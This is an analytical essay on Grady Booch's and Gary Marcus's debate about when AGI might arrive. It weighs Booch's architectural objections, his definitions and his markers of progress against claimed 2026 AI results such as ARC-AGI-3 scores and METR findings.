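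Booch thought AGI was possible. He told Marcus that "the mind is computable" and that he expected people to build an artificial one someday. They disagreed about when. Marcus thought AGI would quite possibly arrive before the end of the century, while Booch thought it would take "a few generations". If a generation is 25 years, three would be 75 years, about as long as Marcus thought it could take. Their estimates were much closer to each other than to Musk's prediction of 2029, made a few months earlier.

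### Parts without a whole

Booch argues that the method behind LLMs won't produce a mind, however far companies push it. "Transformers are not enough," he wrote. "Scale is not enough." A transformer, the network design behind LLMs, calculates how strongly each word in a passage relates to the others and uses that to predict the next one. Scale means more data, bigger networks and more computing power.

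Booch listed what he thought was missing: planning, decision-making, goals, choosing between actions, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and some mechanism for subjective experience. He was fairly optimistic about all of these and expected interesting progress within ten years.

Booch thought nobody knew how to join the parts up. "This is a problem of architecture," he wrote. He uses "architecture" to mean the significant design decisions that determine how the parts of a system form a working whole. A robot with a good memory, a good planner and good cameras could still be useless if it had no way to decide when the planner should consult the memory or when a surprise on camera should interrupt the plan.

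He supported this mainly with history. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, thought formal logic would produce intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum later expected it to come from large stores of expert knowledge. Booch had also studied Soar, ACT-R and other cognitive architectures, which are attempts to design the parts of a mind together. He wrote that their designers all thought they had found the right design, but that there was always much more to do.

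Booch also pointed out that researchers have mapped the whole nervous system of a common worm, yet there are no armies of artificial worms. He said evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to people.

The history is the strongest of this evidence because it shows confident experts making the same mistake for decades. The worm example counts against plans to build a mind by copying a brain's wiring, but OpenAI and xAI don't build LLMs that way. The comparison with evolution proves very little, because evolution had no goal of building a mind and selected designs only through which animals lived or died. Evolution also took a very long time to produce wings, but people developed aircraft much faster.

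Booch had tried to build such a system himself. In a December 2024 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, *Software architecture with Grady Booch*, he said he designed the system, called Self, in about 2014, while working with NASA on robots that could help astronauts. Self combined neural networks with explicit symbols. It drew on Marvin Minsky's idea that a mind is a society of simple agents, Rodney Brooks's layered robot controllers and Douglas Hofstadter's work on self-reference.

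Booch's team used Self with Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot, for jobs such as cleaning filters. According to Coconote's *Insights on Software Engineering Evolution*, a machine transcript of the interview, 35 people worked on Self at its peak. IBM, which was losing money on its Watson business, then fired everyone but Booch. He has practical experience with the problem of joining the parts, but he described no result showing that Self could do what LLMs do.

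### How long is "a few generations"?

Marcus agreed with most of this and wrote that "architecture is all". But he saw no principled reason for AGI to take more than 75 years. He argued that a science can stall for decades and then move fast once somebody finds the key idea.

His main example was genetics. In 1944 Oswald Avery found that genes are made of DNA, not protein. Watson and Crick had the structure of DNA by 1953, with the help of Rosalind Franklin's data, and by 1983 Kary Mullis had invented PCR, a way of copying DNA in the laboratory. All of that took less than 40 years. Marcus wrote that he would still win the bet if AGI needs seven discoveries and researchers make one per decade.

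Marcus asked Booch how many key discoveries were missing and how long they would take. Booch replied that this was "the right question", but he never gave a number. He said that if he had a complete answer, he would be building it. So his estimate of "a few generations" is an experienced engineer's guess and, like Musk's dates, isn't derived from any rule.

Marcus has kept roughly the same view. In a later interview with Keen On America, he predicted that AGI would arrive by 2100, though perhaps not by 2050, and said the technology needed for it probably hadn't been invented yet.

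Booch also compared AGI with Musk's self-driving cars. When Marcus called AGI "mostly a matter of software", Booch told him to ask Musk about full self-driving. In the December 2024 interview, Booch said that he and Marcus had been "voracious and consistent critics of Sam and others" who claim AGI is close, and that Musk had been promising full self-driving for years. "We're not going to get there," he added, because such models are "simply the wrong architecture". He had just mentioned Musk's views on AGI, so "there" could mean either AGI or full self-driving.

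If he meant cars in general, he was wrong. Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That month California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, so unusual situations still cause problems for them.

If Booch meant Musk's approach, Waymo's success doesn't settle whether he was right, because Waymo built a different system. Either way, the comparison with self-driving cars is a good reason to distrust Musk's predicted dates. It is a poor reason to expect AGI to take generations, since driverless taxis arrived years late but within the working lives of the engineers who started on them.

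### A stricter target than Musk's or Altman's

Booch may also have been forecasting something much harder than what Musk and Altman predict. When Marcus asked about the missing discoveries, Booch said he first had to define AGI, and he described a spectrum, all of which he thinks a synthetic mind needs. It begins with intelligence, which covers reasoning and learning. Consciousness and self-consciousness come next, and he linked them to memory and to theories of the world, of other minds and of oneself. The spectrum ends with sentience and sapience, which he didn't define but which usually mean the capacity to feel and something like wisdom.

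Marcus's definition of AGI is much less demanding. It requires only intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term, approved this version. Marcus gave C-3PO and the computer in *Star Trek* as examples. He saw no clear criteria for sentience and asked whether Booch was saying that AGI had to be sentient.

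Booch said he avoids the term AGI and didn't answer yes or no. He then praised Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which also doesn't require feelings.

In December 2024, the host of The Pragmatic Engineer podcast asked Booch what it would take to get from LLMs to AGI. Booch again turned to sentience, and began by explaining why he believed the host was sentient. The podcast titled one chapter of the episode "Why Grady thinks we are a long way off from sentient AI".

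OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and one of Musk's definitions is in terms of doing anything a person with a computer can do. A machine could meet both definitions without feeling anything. IBM, then Booch's employer, also separates AGI from consciousness. Its *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* distinguishes AGI from "strong AI", though a conscious system with the intelligence of an average person would count as both.

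This leaves a large gap in Booch's case. He hasn't named any work that a machine must be sentient to do, so Musk could be right about 2027 even if sentience is generations away.

### What Booch says LLMs cannot do

Booch was more specific later, in the December 2024 interview, when he called LLMs "unreliable narrators" by the nature of their architecture. He said that "they do not reason" and do not understand. A listener also highlighted the "unreliable narrators" phrase in SQLServerCentral's *Unreliable Narrators*.

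Booch still called LLMs unreliable on *Oxide and Friends* in February 2026. He compared an LLM to an energetic intern who "won't shut up" and needs guidance, and said he reads what it writes before any of it goes into his production code. Current models give him reason to be careful. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), so it still fails many of the benchmarks' tasks.

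On the podcast, Booch granted that LLMs can do induction (generalising from examples) and deduction (working out what follows from given facts). He called them "architecturally incapable" only of abductive reasoning. This is a much narrower claim than his statement fourteen months earlier that LLMs don't reason, though he didn't present it as a change of mind.

Booch said LLMs can't reason abductively because they have no theory to build from. He defined abduction as "the production of theories from data". A doctor reasons this way when she sees a fever and a particular rash and concludes that the patient has measles, which would explain both symptoms, although they don't prove it. An LLM trained on all the scientific literature up to the mid-1800s would never discover cells or viruses, Booch said, because they would be outside its training data.

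Half of this example is wrong. Robert Hooke described cells in 1665, and biologists had a theory of them by 1839, so cells would have been in the training data. Viruses are a better choice, since nobody identified one until the 1890s. But researchers did so by passing infected sap through very fine filters and finding that it still made plants sick, not just by reasoning from old papers. An LLM with no laboratory would lack their evidence and perhaps their reasoning too.

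The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer to what Booch was talking about. It puts an AI in small, unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. The AI has to explore, guess the goal and work out how each environment works, which is producing theories from data on a small scale. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

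Astra scored 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100% in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

These scores are hard to reconcile with Booch's claim that LLMs are "architecturally incapable" of this kind of reasoning. Guessing the rules of a game somebody designed is far easier than explaining an epidemic, as Booch could point out, but a difference in difficulty doesn't support his claim that LLMs can't reason this way at all.

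The gap between Astra's two scores also supports Booch's emphasis on architecture. The model was the same both times, but changing how the system around it handled memory, an architectural decision in Booch's sense, raised the score by 37 percentage points. However, the result weakens his case against near-term AGI, because the change was fairly simple.

AI has also produced mathematics that was not in its training data. In September 2026, as the AGI Society noted, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it does more than repeat familiar work, but it is weaker evidence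 about abduction, because a proof shows what follows from axioms and doesn't explain an observation.

### Booch's own markers

Near the end of the dialogue, Booch said one thing that would impress him was an AI that could say it didn't know how to do something, work out how to learn it, play with it for a while and keep trying until it got a reasonable result. He said this would be a "momentous shift".

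He also wanted an AI that could apply what it had learned in video games to a completely different task, such as controlling a shipyard crane, navigating a New York street to go shopping, or making a meal in a "never-before-seen kitchen". Marcus accepted this second marker and said that when software could do it, one of them would owe the other a pizza. Neither marker requires sentience, so both are much easier to test than Booch's spectrum.

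AI has partly met the first marker. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results show a model learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, without being told the rules. Models can also keep working for much longer than they could in 2023. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

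But those are largely software tasks, and succeeding half the time is not very reliable. A model also usually does not retain what it has learned after a session ends, unless it has saved notes, whereas a person who has learned to drive a crane still knows how the next morning.

The second marker is harder to judge. Waymo's cars can navigate a city, which is part of the shopping trip, but engineers built them specifically to drive. Booch was asking for one AI that could apply its skills from one kind of work to another.

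The AGI Society, which has its own academic conference and journal, raised a similar problem in its September report. It was responding to Brockman's remark about Astra and to the claim by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, that "AGI has arrived". Neither had defined AGI or given a test for it. The society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, while acknowledging that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

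The report's list runs from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, to ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up. They said that completing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. For the imitation game, the report relied on evidence from earlier GPT models, and it noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work, since the proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different OpenAI model.

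That warning applies to Booch's second marker. An AI that proves theorems and another that drives taxis are not a single AI that can do both. Astra by itself covers a very wide range of digital work, including mathematics, browsing, programming and cybersecurity, far more than the game-playing systems Booch had in mind in 2023 could do. But none of the scores the AGI Society highlights for it involves a robot, a crane or a kitchen, so on that evidence the second marker is unmet.

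Booch has argued for years that human intelligence grew out of having a body. In February 2026, he told The Pragmatic Engineer that much of today's AI is "disembodied", with no connection to the physical world.

Musk's August 2026 forecast covered only digital tasks, so the kitchen example doesn't count against it. The example would be a fair test of his September forecast, which covered every field.
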